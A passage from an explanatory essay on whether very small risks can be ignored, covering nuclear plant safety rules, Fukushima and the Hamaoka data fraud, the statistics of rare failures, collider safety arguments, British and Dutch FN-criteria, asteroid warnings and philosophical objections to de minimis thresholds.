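Better preparation would have cost far less than a seawall, and TEPCO could have justified it without settling the argument about the 2002 forecast. One air-cooled generator at Unit 6 kept working after the tsunami, and workers used its power to cool the fuel in Units 5 and 6, which were already shut down for inspection. At Tokai No. 2, a plant further down the coast, the operator had been raising the wall around its seawater pumps from 4.9 to 6.1 metres. The work was unfinished when the tsunami arrived, reaching about 5.4 metres. One of the three pumps flooded, but the other two kept running and the reactor cooled safely.

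Regulators have since tried to make emergency plans cover even events too rare to determine the height of the wall. In the European Union's stress tests of 2011 and 2012, operators had to work out how far conditions could exceed the design basis before a plant reached a "cliff edge", where a small further change would make its condition abruptly worse. They also had to work out how long the plant would last without power or cooling. The European Commission estimated that the resulting improvements would cost 10 to 25 billion euros.

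American operators bought portable pumps and generators and set up two national depots with more. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's staff wanted plants to protect this equipment against the floods and earthquakes in updated estimates, which were sometimes more severe than the original ones. In the final rule of 2019, a majority of commissioners required protection only against the events each plant was originally designed to withstand, known as its design basis, and left the updated estimates to case-by-case review. At some plants, a flood beyond the design basis could therefore destroy the equipment needed to respond to it.

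Japan's 2013 rules require separate backup facilities that could cool a reactor after a terrorist attack or a deliberate aircraft crash, but give operators several years to build them. TEPCO could have run Unit 7 at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa without them until the October 2025 deadline. *News Watch*, published by the Japanese anti-nuclear group CNIC, reports that TEPCO would miss that deadline by nearly four years. TEPCO (2026) announced another revision to the plant's construction schedule in November.

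### "Practically eliminated"

The design standard of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) goes further for new plants and requires designers to "practically eliminate" conditions that could lead to an early or large release of radioactive material. A release is early if there is no time to protect the people nearby, and large if temporary, local measures would not be enough to protect them. European law has set a similar objective for new plants since 2014. In 2015 the members of the main nuclear safety treaty adopted a weaker, non-binding version after the United States and others opposed a Swiss proposal to amend the treaty.

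Under the IAEA's definition, designers can eliminate a condition by making it physically impossible. For example, hydrogen can't explode without oxygen, so the containment vessels at Fukushima were full of nitrogen. But hydrogen leaked from them into the surrounding buildings and exploded there.

Alternatively, designers can show "with a high level of confidence" that the condition is extremely unlikely to arise, which is still a de minimis threshold. No safety system could cope with a sudden rupture of the steel vessel around the core, so designers rely on good steel and regular inspections, and conclude that it will not happen. They made the same argument before the term "practical elimination" was in use.

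In other cases the threshold has moved. Some new reactors have a *core catcher*, a structure under the vessel that spreads out and cools molten fuel. Finland requires the chance of a large release to be below 1 in 2 million per reactor-year. The American benchmark for large early releases is 20 times higher, at 1 in 100,000, though the two countries define the release differently. The demand for high confidence also means that a low estimate from weak evidence should no longer be enough. But Japan's 2006 guide already covered extremely rare tsunamis, and TEPCO still treated a 15.7-metre wave as a subject for further research.

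Any such rule also depends on honest estimates from the operator. The Hamaoka plant stands in the expected source area of a huge earthquake, and its owner, Chubu Electric, wanted to restart two reactors there. The company told the regulator that it had simulated 20 sets of seismic waves under different conditions and chosen the one closest to the average. According to Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026), a committee of outside lawyers found that employees had picked the wave they wanted, then selected the other 19 to make it look average. At least 208 of 225 suspect assessments involved false explanations, concealment or other improper practices.

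World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026) reports that employees felt pressure from senior managers to manipulate the data. Kyodo's *2009 quake may have prompted data rigging by central Japan nuclear operator* (2026) cites a source who said the practice may have begun after a 2009 earthquake shook one of the plant's reactors beyond its design limits. Chubu withdrew its applications in September 2026. Three years earlier, the regulator had finished a nine-year review and accepted 1,200 gal, about 1.2 times the acceleration of gravity, as a reasonable maximum for the shaking at Hamaoka, according to 新华社's *报告证实日本核电站地震评估造假* (2026).

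## Can anyone know that a probability is that low?

Honest engineers can also be badly wrong about very small probabilities. Checking their estimates by counting how often the disaster happens takes far too long.

Suppose a system has an unknown chance p of failing on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians commonly reject any value of p that would make such a clean record less than 5 per cent likely. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

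p ≈ 3 ÷ n

After 300 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 100, the 95 per cent upper bound.

To confirm that a failure rate is within the aircraft certifiers' limit of one in a billion per flight hour, a manufacturer would need 3 billion hours without a failure. The fleet of 5,000 aircraft in the earlier example flies only 300 million hours before the last one is scrapped. Even with no failures in that time, the manufacturer could conclude only that the rate was below one in 100 million per hour, which is ten times the limit. If the manufacturer changes the design, the earlier hours count for less because they come from a different system.

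Butler and Finelli, working at NASA, showed in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that the same problem affects software that people's lives depend on. They found that even extrapolating from the way failures become rarer as programmers fix bugs would take too much testing. Running several separately written programs side by side doesn't solve the problem either, because they may share causes of failure, as the two flight computers did.

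Anyone who estimates the risk from a new system at one in a billion is relying on an argument as well as on test results.

### The Space Shuttle

NASA's managers put the chance of losing a Space Shuttle and its crew at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100. The physicist Richard Feynman compared these estimates in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, written for the commission that investigated the loss of Challenger in January 1986. He noted that if the managers were right, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. Challenger was lost on the 25th Shuttle flight, and the 24 safe flights before it had ruled out only risks above about 1 in 8 per flight.

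The record of earlier solid-fuel rockets was better evidence. Of nearly 2,900 flights, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Each Shuttle used two such rockets, and Feynman thought that great care might bring each one's failure rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. NASA officials objected that the older rockets were unmanned. Because the Shuttle carried people, they wrote, its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

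He also pointed out that a system with a high risk of failure usually gives some warning. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the booster rockets, once to a third of the seal's radius. In a test, a seal had failed only when someone cut it to a depth of one full radius, so officials spoke of a "safety factor of three". But the designers had not meant the seals to erode at all. Feynman wrote that if a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under an ordinary load, the design has failed, even though the bridge is still standing.

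NASA lost a second Shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, and ended the programme in 2011 after 135 flights. The chance of losing two or more Shuttles in that many flights was less than one in a million by the managers' figure and about 39 per cent by the engineers' figure.

Even the engineers were too optimistic about the early flights. According to a news report quoted by collectSPACE, a space history site, a later NASA study put the risk at 1 in 9 on each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 on each of the next 16. If so, NASA had about a 7 per cent chance of completing the first 24 flights safely. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) found that the risk barely improved over the first 25 flights and fell significantly only after NASA had learned what to fix from events such as the two accidents.

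### When the argument may be wrong

Feynman was criticising poor reasoning, but a careful argument can also contain a mistake that nobody has noticed. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out what this means for very low estimates. When experts calculate the probability of a disaster, they give its probability on the assumption that their argument is sound. The probability that matters for a decision also includes the possibility that it isn't:

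P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a report puts the risk of some catastrophe at one in a billion. The report looks solid, so a reader gives it only a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw. If it does, the reader still thinks the catastrophe unlikely, at 1 in 1,000. The total is

0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

or about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Almost all of this comes from the second term, so it would make no practical difference if the experts refined their estimate to one in a trillion.

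The chance of a flaw may be higher than 1 in 1,000. Journals retract only about 6 in 100,000 biomedical papers, but one statistical study estimated that they would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted. However, physicists may make fewer mistakes than medical researchers, and few papers are checked as thoroughly as a report on whether an experiment could destroy the world.

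Ord and colleagues divide the possible flaws into errors of theory, model and calculation. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin used the Earth's heat to calculate that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. His theory was inadequate because nobody then knew about radioactivity, which produces more heat. In 1954 American weapon designers expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15. They understood the physics, but their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. The fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died. In 1999 NASA lost a spacecraft at Mars because of a calculation error, in which one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

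The correction matters only when the estimated risk is very low and the stakes are very high. Adding one in a million to a risk of 10 per cent changes almost nothing, and few people would worry about an extra one-in-a-million chance of a house fire.

### What the Moon's survival can show

Particle colliders are the main test case. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, began smashing gold nuclei together in 2000. Some people feared that the collisions might produce a *strangelet*, a hypothetical clump of matter containing a type of quark that ordinary matter lacks. If strangelets were stable and negatively charged, one might attract nearby nuclei and convert them into more of the same matter until it had consumed the Earth.

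Brookhaven's director appointed a committee, which wrote *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*. The committee thought theory alone ruled out a catastrophe, but it also looked for evidence in nature. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have been hitting the Moon for 4.5 billion years. If such collisions made dangerous strangelets, the Moon should no longer exist.

The comparison isn't exact, because a strangelet made by a cosmic ray would shoot into the Moon at great speed and might break up before it stopped, whereas two beams that meet head-on could leave one almost at rest. In *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, the physicists Dar, De Rujula and Heinz noted that one traditional argument from the Moon's survival showed only that the risk was below about 1 in 1,000 over five years. They found a tighter bound by considering cosmic rays that collide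 with each other in open space. Any strangelets made in these collisions would slow down, end up in newly forming stars and make those stars explode. They concluded from the number of exploding stars astronomers see that the risk from ten years of RHIC was below 2 in 100 million.

In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) accepted that the true risk was probably zero, but objected to how the physicists had interpreted their bounds. Dar and his colleagues had written that it would be safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. If the risk were as high as their bound of 2 in a billion per year, the chance of destroying the Earth in that time would be about 63 per cent. The Brookhaven committee had at first said that a bound of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". It withdrew such remarks after Kent criticised them. Its revised bounds ran from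 2 in 100 billion to 1 in 100,000, depending on the assumptions.

These bounds are also weaker than they appear. The Moon's survival counts as one very long trial without a failure. The committee's figures correspond to an average of one dangerous strangelet in the Moon's lifetime. At that rate, the Moon would still have had a 37 per cent chance of surviving. To meet the 95 per cent standard, the bounds should be three times higher.

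Kent then multiplied the bounds by the world's population, about 6 billion at the time. A risk of 2 in 100 million comes to 120 expected deaths, and 1 in 100,000 comes to 60,000. He doubted that any government would have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people. De Rujula called the multiplication "absurd".

For comparison, Kent used British policy on nuclear waste, which set a limit of one in a million per year on events that would typically kill about five people. If a disaster is worse at least in proportion to the number of people it kills, the equivalent limit for destroying the Earth is about one in a million billion per year. Some people at the laboratories preferred to compare the risk from RHIC with the risk of extinction from an asteroid, which Kent put at 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion per year. He replied that a natural danger doesn't justify adding an avoidable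 one. He conceded that the benefits of research might justify a higher risk, but physicists would then have to defend it as acceptable rather than negligible.

A single safety argument probably could not meet Kent's limit. If the argument had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below one in a trillion.

The Brookhaven argument had a flaw. In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because people can exist only on a planet that has survived. Even after correcting for this, they put the risk below one in a trillion per year, which was lower than the earlier bound but still a thousand times Kent's limit.

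### Black holes at the Large Hadron Collider

CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC), near Geneva, raised a different fear, that it would create tiny black holes. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) again relied on cosmic rays, some of which hit stars and planets at higher energies than the LHC can reach, and concluded that there was no danger.

*Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (Giddings and Mangano, 2008) is a longer analysis that combines several arguments. Theory predicts that such black holes would evaporate at once. If they didn't, they would probably keep an electric charge. The Earth would already have stopped charged ones produced by cosmic rays, and it has not been harmed. If they were stable and neutral, they would either grow too slowly to matter in the Earth's lifetime or already have destroyed white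 dwarfs, very dense stars that astronomers know have survived for billions of years.

Mangano later spoke of a probability below 1 in 10⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), but nobody can be that sure of having made no mistake. Ord and colleagues admired the layered argument but did not think it settled the matter. If society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, and the chance that the argument is flawed is only 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw must still be below about 0.15 per cent to stay within that limit, with 6.5 billion people alive. Ord and colleagues thought it overly bold to assume this without a further argument.

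This seems too pessimistic, because a mistake in the paper on white dwarfs would not make black holes appear. A disaster would also require gravity to be far stronger at short distances than physicists have observed, and the black holes would have to lose their charge but somehow not evaporate. If someone put the chance of all this at 1 in 100 million, the total risk would be 1 in a trillion, or 0.0065 expected deaths. But the 1 in 100 million would also be a guess, and it would depend on theories that could be wrong.

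Physicists will have to repeat the work for more powerful machines. Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production at future 100 TeV collider*, have already done so for a proposed collider with about seven times the LHC's energy.

### Igniting the atmosphere

Scientists first faced a question of this kind in 1942, when the physicist Edward Teller asked at a meeting in Berkeley whether the heat of an atomic bomb could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse and release enough energy to set off the rest of the atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer took the problem to his superior, Arthur Compton, and Hans Bethe calculated that such a reaction was extremely unlikely. But when the first bomb was tested in July 1945, nobody had yet measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024, *Manhattan Project astrophysics*).

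In a secret report the following year, Teller and two colleagues compared the energy that fusion would produce with the energy the hot air would lose as radiation. The losses were always greater, even on pessimistic assumptions. They still mentioned a "distant probability" that the air might burn in some more complicated way, and recommended further work. Experiments in the 1950s showed that nitrogen fuses less readily than they had assumed.

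The story that Compton accepted a specific limit on the risk is much less certain. It comes from a 1959 magazine interview by the novelist Pearl Buck. Kent gives the reported limit as three in a million, but Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives it as one in three million. No known calculation produced either number. Bethe said Buck had completely misunderstood Compton, though Kent finds it odd that Compton never corrected her. Enrico Fermi took bets before the test on whether the atmosphere would catch fire, but Bethe said he was joking to relieve the tension.

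Bethe told Horgan that he had been completely certain the atmosphere would not ignite. He was right, and the large margin in the calculation gave him good reason for confidence. But nine years later, the designers of Castle Bravo, at the same Los Alamos laboratory, missed an important reaction.

### Does model error rule out everything?

One reply to Ord and colleagues is that a mistake could just as easily have made an estimate too high. They agree in general. The upper limits that cancer regulators use, for instance, are probably too high more often than too low. But an estimate of one in a billion leaves hardly any room for the true figure to be lower, so allowing for error almost always raises the estimate.

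This shows which way to correct the estimate, but not by how much. In the worked example, the answer of one in a million depends on assuming that a flaw would leave a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. If that chance were one in a million instead, the total would be only 2 in a billion. An error in an astronomer's proof that the Moon won't fall next week should hardly worry anyone, because there is so much other evidence that it will stay where it is.

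Another reply is that the argument would forbid everything, since nobody can prove beyond all doubt that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that there is no plausible way for a pencil to do this, so not dropping it seems just as dangerous, and the two risks cancel out. This answer works less well for a collider, because people can describe how running it might cause a disaster, and it is harder to describe how leaving it off would. Caution still carries some risk, since Kent allows that abandoning research could lead to deaths if it prevented some future discovery.

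Refusing to use rough probabilities doesn't solve the problem either. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out, in comparing Challenger with AI, that someone still has to choose and that doing nothing is one of the options.

People can look for further arguments that don't share the weaknesses of the first. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. If the chance of catastrophe in that case is 1 in 1,000, the second term falls to one in a billion. Ord and colleagues also suggest that one team should try to show that an experiment is dangerous while another assesses it neutrally. But if both teams learned the same physics, they may make the same mistake.

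## Should the threshold be lower when more people could die?

Kent's limit for the collider was so low because he divided a tolerable number of deaths by the number of people who could die. A threshold on individual risk doesn't account for how many people could die. If an event would kill everyone on Earth, each person's risk of dying from it is the probability of the event. A limit of one in a million per person per year would therefore allow a one-in-a-million yearly chance of human extinction. In a population of 8 billion, that is 8,000 expected deaths a year. British regulators use one in a million as a guideline for individuals, but they have a separate criterion for accidents that could kill many people at once.

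### Britain's limits for individuals

In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield, who led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk. HSE published them for nuclear power in 1988, and in 2001 its *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* extended the framework to other industries.

The framework sorts risks of death into three regions. A risk is normally unacceptable, whatever the benefits, if it is above 1 in 1,000 a year for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 a year for a member of the public who has it imposed on them "in the wider interest of society". A risk below about one in a million a year is "broadly acceptable", and inspectors do not usually ask for more precautions. A risk in between is tolerable only if the employer has reduced it as far as is reasonably practicable.

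That means taking any precaution whose cost is not grossly disproportionate to its benefit. Suppose a factory exposes 500 neighbours to a risk of 1 in 20,000 a year each, and a better valve would cut this to 1 in 100,000. The valve would prevent

500 × (0.00005 − 0.00001) = 0.02 deaths a year

or 0.4 deaths over 20 years. In 2001 HSE valued preventing one death at about £1 million, which makes the valve worth about £400,000. The factory would have to fit it at a cost of £500,000, but probably not at £40 million. No statute says where between those figures the duty ends. In UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), ministers promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in law for the nuclear industry.

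The upper limits rarely matter, because even dangerous industries do much better. In 1999–2000 about 1 in 21,000 construction workers died at work. The one-in-a-million guideline has had more influence, especially on nuclear sites. The Office for Nuclear Regulation combined it with the linear no-threshold model, which puts the risk of fatal cancer at 5 per cent per sievert of radiation:

0.000001 ÷ 0.05 = 0.00002 sieverts, or 0.02 millisieverts, a year

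The average person in Britain receives about 2.7 millisieverts a year from all sources. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, operators and inspectors treat the 0.02 millisievert figure as a target to reach, although it was meant to be the point at which inspectors stop asking for more protection. The regulator also lowered some of its dose targets in 2006 because average doses in the industry had fallen, although estimates of the risk had hardly changed.

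The taskforce wanted the government to presume that any risk at or below the broadly acceptable level is already low enough. This would bring the guideline closer to a de minimis threshold. At present, the legal duty to take reasonably practicable precautions continues below one in a million, although inspectors rarely enforce it there. The government kept the framework and promised that a panel would define its terms for nuclear sites by June 2026. At the end of September, Wangmo (2026) reported in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* that the definitions were more than 90 days late.

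HSE acts on some risks below the guideline. In the late 1990s, gas killed about 1 in 1.5 million people in Britain each year, but the risk was higher for tenants whose landlords skipped safety checks, so inspectors took enforcement action against landlords.

### How often, and how many

For accidents that could kill many people, analysts draw an *FN-curve*, which plots the yearly frequency F of accidents that kill N or more people against N.

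Suppose a chemical plant could have a fire that kills 5 people once in 2,000 years, a toxic leak that kills 60 once in 10,000 years, and an explosion that kills 500 once in 100,000 years. Only the leak and the explosion kill 50 or more, so F(50), the yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least 50 people, is 0.0001 + 0.00001, or about 1 in 9,000. HSE regards a site as intolerable if F(50) is more than 1 in 5,000, so this plant is below that limit.

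The figure comes from Canvey Island on the Thames, where people lived near several large industrial installations. Parliament discussed reports on the danger, and after some improvements ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable. The British criterion is therefore based on a political decision about one place.

It also covers only one size of accident. The simplest way to extend it is to keep frequency times deaths constant. Since 50 × 1/5,000 is 0.01, the limit becomes

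F(N) = 0.01 ÷ N

and an accident that kills ten times as many people must be a tenth as frequent. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter in a Dutch engineering textbook, gives a much steeper line for industrial sites in the Netherlands:

F(N) = 0.001 ÷ N²

Here ten times the deaths requires a hundredth of the frequency.

| Deaths | British criterion, extended | Dutch line |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 1,000 a year | 1 in 100,000 a year |
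| 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 a year | 1 in 2.5 million a year |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100,000 a year | 1 in a billion a year |

The plant in the example meets the extended British limit but exceeds the Dutch one for all three accidents. Dutch authorities may still approve a site above their limit if they can justify it, and they must also justify approving one below it.

The square in the Dutch formula can be derived from a limit proposed by a Dutch committee on flood defences. The committee proposed limiting the expected number of deaths plus three standard deviations (the standard deviation measures how much the yearly toll typically varies from its average). If an accident kills N people and has a small yearly probability p, the expected number of deaths is p × N and the standard deviation is about N × √p. An accident with a 1 in 100 chance of killing one person and an accident with a 1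 in 10,000 chance of killing 100 both have 0.01 expected deaths, but the first scores about 0.3 on the committee's measure and the second about 3. For rare accidents, the standard deviation makes up nearly all of the score, so if N rises tenfold, p has to fall to a hundredth of its previous value to keep the score roughly the same.

### Is one large accident worse than many small ones?

This derivation assumes that people should care about the spread as well as the average. According to TU Delft, the usual reason is the public's aversion to large accidents.

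But each victim loses just as much in a small accident as in a large one. Suppose a government can afford only one of two programmes. A road programme would prevent ten crashes a year that each kill one person. A factory programme would remove a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of an explosion that kills 1,000 people, which is one expected death a year. If harm grows with the square of the number killed, the road deaths count as 10 and the explosion as 0.001 × 1,000², or 1,000. The government would then choose the factory programme, and over a century about 900 more people would die on average than if it had chosen the road programme.

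A large accident can also disrupt society, as the one at Fukushima did, but an analyst can estimate that harm and add it to the total instead of counting each death more heavily. Nothing suggests that the harm from disruption generally grows with the square of the number of deaths.

Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, object to the lines themselves, whatever their slope. A line tests a site only at its worst point and ignores the rest of the curve. Consider a plant whose curve follows the extended British line exactly, from 1 death up to 1,000. It passes. Its expected deaths are the sum of F(N) over every N:

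0.01 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000) ≈ 0.075 a year

At another plant, the only possible accident would kill 1,000 people and is expected once in 90,000 years. This plant fails because the limit for an accident that kills 1,000 people is once in 100,000 years. Yet its expected deaths are only 0.011 a year, about a seventh as many as at the other plant.

The verdict can also depend on how an assessor groups the sites. Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, consider two systems that just meet the line F(N) = 1 ÷ N. On average, one has an accident that kills 10 people every 10 years, and the other has one that kills 100 people every 100 years. Together they cause 0.11 accidents a year that kill 10 or more. The pair fails if an assessor treats it as one system and applies the same line, because the limit for 10 or more deaths is 0.1 a year. If the assessor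 doubles the limit because there are two systems, the pair uses only 55 per cent of it.

Evans and Verlander would instead minimise *expected disutility*, or average harm. This can still favour preventing large accidents, provided someone states how much worse large accidents are and applies the same weights everywhere. But it has no upper limit. HSE thinks society regards some risks as unacceptable, however unlikely, because their consequences would be too extreme, and a rule that only compares averages can't exclude a risk on those grounds.

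### Extending the lines to 8 billion deaths

If the British limit continued in proportion up to the whole of humanity, it would be

0.01 ÷ 8,000,000,000 = 0.00000000000125

or roughly one in a trillion a year. This goes far beyond what the criterion was made for. HSE warned that it might not be valid even for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium, and 8 billion deaths is 160 million times the 50 that it specifies. The formula also leaves out everyone who would have been born later. And the answer depends heavily on the starting point: Kent began with a rule for nuclear waste and arrived at a limit about a thousand times lower.

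The Dutch line gives

0.001 ÷ 8,000,000,000² ≈ 1.6 ÷ 10²³

or one in 64 billion trillion a year. The universe is about 14 billion years old. A risk at this limit would cause one expected death every 8 trillion years, and the line would still count anything higher as too dangerous. The natural risk of extinction from an asteroid, on Kent's lowest figure, is 64 trillion times as large. Nobody could ever show that an activity met such a limit, because the chance of a mistake in the safety argument would swamp it. A government that took the line seriously at this scale would have to ban anything for which someone could describe a route to extinction.

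The British figure of one in a trillion would also be very hard to demonstrate, but it is still useful for comparison with limits on individual risk, such as the US reactor safety goals. If Britain's criterion for industrial accidents were extended in proportion to the number of deaths, the limit for an event that kills everyone would be 800,000 times stricter than the country's one-in-a-million guideline.

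*A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, written by a former ExxonMobil engineer for MIRI, an AI safety institute, similarly extends an oil company's risk chart to human extinction. The engineer cautions that such charts cover one project's yearly risk, while estimates for AI usually cover a whole field over many years. The engineer also notes that the comparison leaves out the benefits.

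### An asteroid at 3 per cent

Formal responses to natural hazards can begin at much higher probabilities. The International Asteroid Warning Network issues a notification when an asteroid more than 10 metres wide has a more than 1 per cent chance of hitting the Earth. In January 2025 it issued one for 2024 YR4, which then had a 1.3 per cent chance of impact on 22 December 2032. The European Space Agency's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* put the asteroid's width at 40 to 90 metres, large enough to severely damage a local region.

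The probability peaked in February at 2.8 per cent according to ESA (2025) and 3.1 per cent according to IAWN (2025). By 23 February it had fallen to 0.004 per cent, or about 1 in 26,000.

It is normal for the estimated chance of an impact to rise and then collapse. Suppose the first observations leave a band of possible positions 100 times as wide as the Earth, with the Earth somewhere inside it. If every position is equally likely, the chance of impact is 1 per cent. If better observations narrow the band to 33 Earth widths and the Earth is still inside, the chance rises to 3 per cent. Further narrowing usually leaves the Earth outside the band, and the chance drops to almost nothing.

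A 1 per cent chance over nearly eight years is about 1 in 800 a year. If the impact were certain to kill 1,000 people, the extended British limit for a factory would be 1 in 100,000 a year, which is 125 times lower. But the 1 per cent level is a trigger for official warnings and coordinated observation, not a risk that astronomers think people should accept. Automated systems had flagged 2024 YR4 well before it reached that level, and telescopes were already following it. ESA explained that if an asteroid wider than 50 metres stays above 1 per cent, a group of space agencies may also recommend further action to the United Nations. About 99 in 100 asteroids that only just reach 1 per cent will miss, and a much lower level would mean many more alarms.

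### Does it matter who causes the risk?

Part of the difference between factories and asteroids is that somebody chooses to build a factory. HSE observed that people want the risks others impose on them to be much lower than the risks they take themselves. The benefits may also go to other people. A dam, for example, endangers the people just below it and supplies water to people further away. The Dutch flood committee considered who benefits when it proposed limits on individual risk. It suggested 1 in 100,000 a year for flooding, since people gain something from living in a prosperous delta, and 1 in a million a year for a factory whose neighbours gain nothing.

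Cost also explains some of the gap. HSE treats proposed housing near a chemical plant differently from existing housing, because refusing permission costs little compared with rebuilding the plant. Not starting a dangerous activity is often the cheapest precaution, but it isn't an option for natural hazards.

The nuclear industry calls the distinction a "double standard". In World Nuclear News' *New approach to very low radiation doses needed, says nuclear industry* (2026), its trade association points out that a return flight from London to New York gives a passenger 0.08 millisieverts, four times the yearly British target for people living near a nuclear site. The association wants a cut-off below which regulators would not try to reduce doses further. Its members would save money under such a rule, and unlike passengers who choose to fly, the neighbours did not choose the reactor. But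 few people choose their home by its natural radiation either. Radon raises the average yearly dose in Cornwall to 8.3 millisieverts, and the extra 5.6 millisieverts is 280 times the target.

Consent is a good reason to ask more of someone who profits from endangering others, but a weaker one when strict limits expose the same people to something worse. People haven't consented to pollution from gas power stations either, and the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce argued that when safety rules delay a reactor, these stations burn more gas and the pollution harms people's health.

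The line between natural and imposed risks also moves as people learn to prevent disasters. London's flood risk became partly a matter of policy once engineers could build the Thames Barrier. If a space agency tried to deflect an asteroid but didn't push it far enough, the impact could shift from one country to another, whose people would then face a risk the agency had imposed on them.

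## Is every cut-off arbitrary?

For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the Dutch limit for industrial sites is 10,000 times stricter than the British criterion when that criterion is extended in proportion to the number of deaths, and no fact about chemical plants shows which is right. In *What Is a De Minimis Risk?* (2002), the philosopher Martin Peterson examined three ways to set a threshold, rejected them all and proposed a fourth. Lundgren and Stefánsson review his arguments, also criticize his proposal, and conclude that de minimis thresholds have no place in a theory of how people should choose.

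### The natural level of a hazard

Some writers would treat a man-made risk as de minimis if it is no larger than the risk of the same kind that nature already imposes. This would spare officials from having to pick a number. But some natural risks are large, as Peterson pointed out, and radon is one of them. At the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's figure of 5 in 10,000 per rem, the 0.3 rem that Americans receive from natural sources each year carries a risk over 70 years of

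0.3 × 0.0005 × 70 ≈ 0.01

or about 1 in 100. An industry that doubled everyone's dose would count as imposing a de minimis risk, although the added risk would be 10,000 times the FDA's figure for drug residues.

The proposal also sets no cut-off for hazards that don't occur in nature, such as the failure of a flight computer. And the size of natural risks doesn't by itself determine what risks people ought to accept. The Commission avoided the worst of these problems by setting its reactor safety goals at 0.1 per cent of the risks people already face, but it still had to choose that percentage.

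### Harm that nobody can detect

Another proposal is to ignore a risk if scientists could never tell afterwards whether it had done harm. Peterson's objection comes from the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who made it in *The Moral Significance of Indetectable Effects* (1999) and repeated it in a talk, *Seven Myths of Risk* (2000). Hansson imagines three substances, with 1,000 people exposed to each.

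| Substance | Disease | Cases without exposure | Cases with exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A rare liver cancer | About 0 | 5 |
| B | Leukaemia | 10 | 15 |
| C | Lung cancer | 100 | 105 |

Substances A, B and C each make five more people ill. With A, doctors know who the victims are, because almost nobody gets the cancer it causes otherwise. With B, they may notice that there are too many cases but can't tell which five the substance caused. With C, they can't tell that anything is wrong, because chance alone would produce 105 or more cases about a third of the time. A rule that ignored undetectable harm would permit C and might ban A, although both add the same 0.5 percentage points to each person's risk.

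Hansson is a little optimistic about B, since chance would produce 15 or more leukaemia cases about 8 per cent of the time. But this helps the argument, because it shows that detection also depends on how many people researchers can study. If a million people were exposed to C, the risk to each person would be the same, but there would be about 5,000 extra cases on top of 100,000, too many to attribute to chance.

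The proposal would also set the threshold very high. As a rough rule, according to Hansson, researchers can reliably detect an increase in a disease only if it becomes at least about a tenth more common. Lung cancer and heart disease each have a lifetime risk of around 10 per cent, so an added risk of 1 in 100 may go unnoticed. Regulators usually discuss limits 100 to 10,000 times lower than that.

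In a 1996 statement quoted by Hansson, the Health Physics Society, a body of radiation safety specialists, advised against estimating the risk to anyone who received less than 5 rem in one year or 10 rem in a lifetime, on top of natural radiation. It added that such people would most likely suffer no health effects at all. On the Commission's assumption, 10 rem carries a risk of 0.5 per cent, the same as Hansson's substances. One person who receives that dose will most likely be unharmed, but if 1,000 people each receive it, the expected number of cancers is five and the chance of none is less than 1 per cent.

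Adler notes that proof of harm matters more to a court deciding who caused a death than to a regulator trying to prevent one. It is also a poor guide to the size of a risk. Even if two factories each add a 1 in 10 chance of the same cancer, it may be impossible to say which one made a patient ill.

### An exact number or a vague one

The remaining option is to choose a number, such as 1 in a million. Peterson asked why anyone should ignore a lifetime risk of 1 in a million but not one of 1.00001 in a million.

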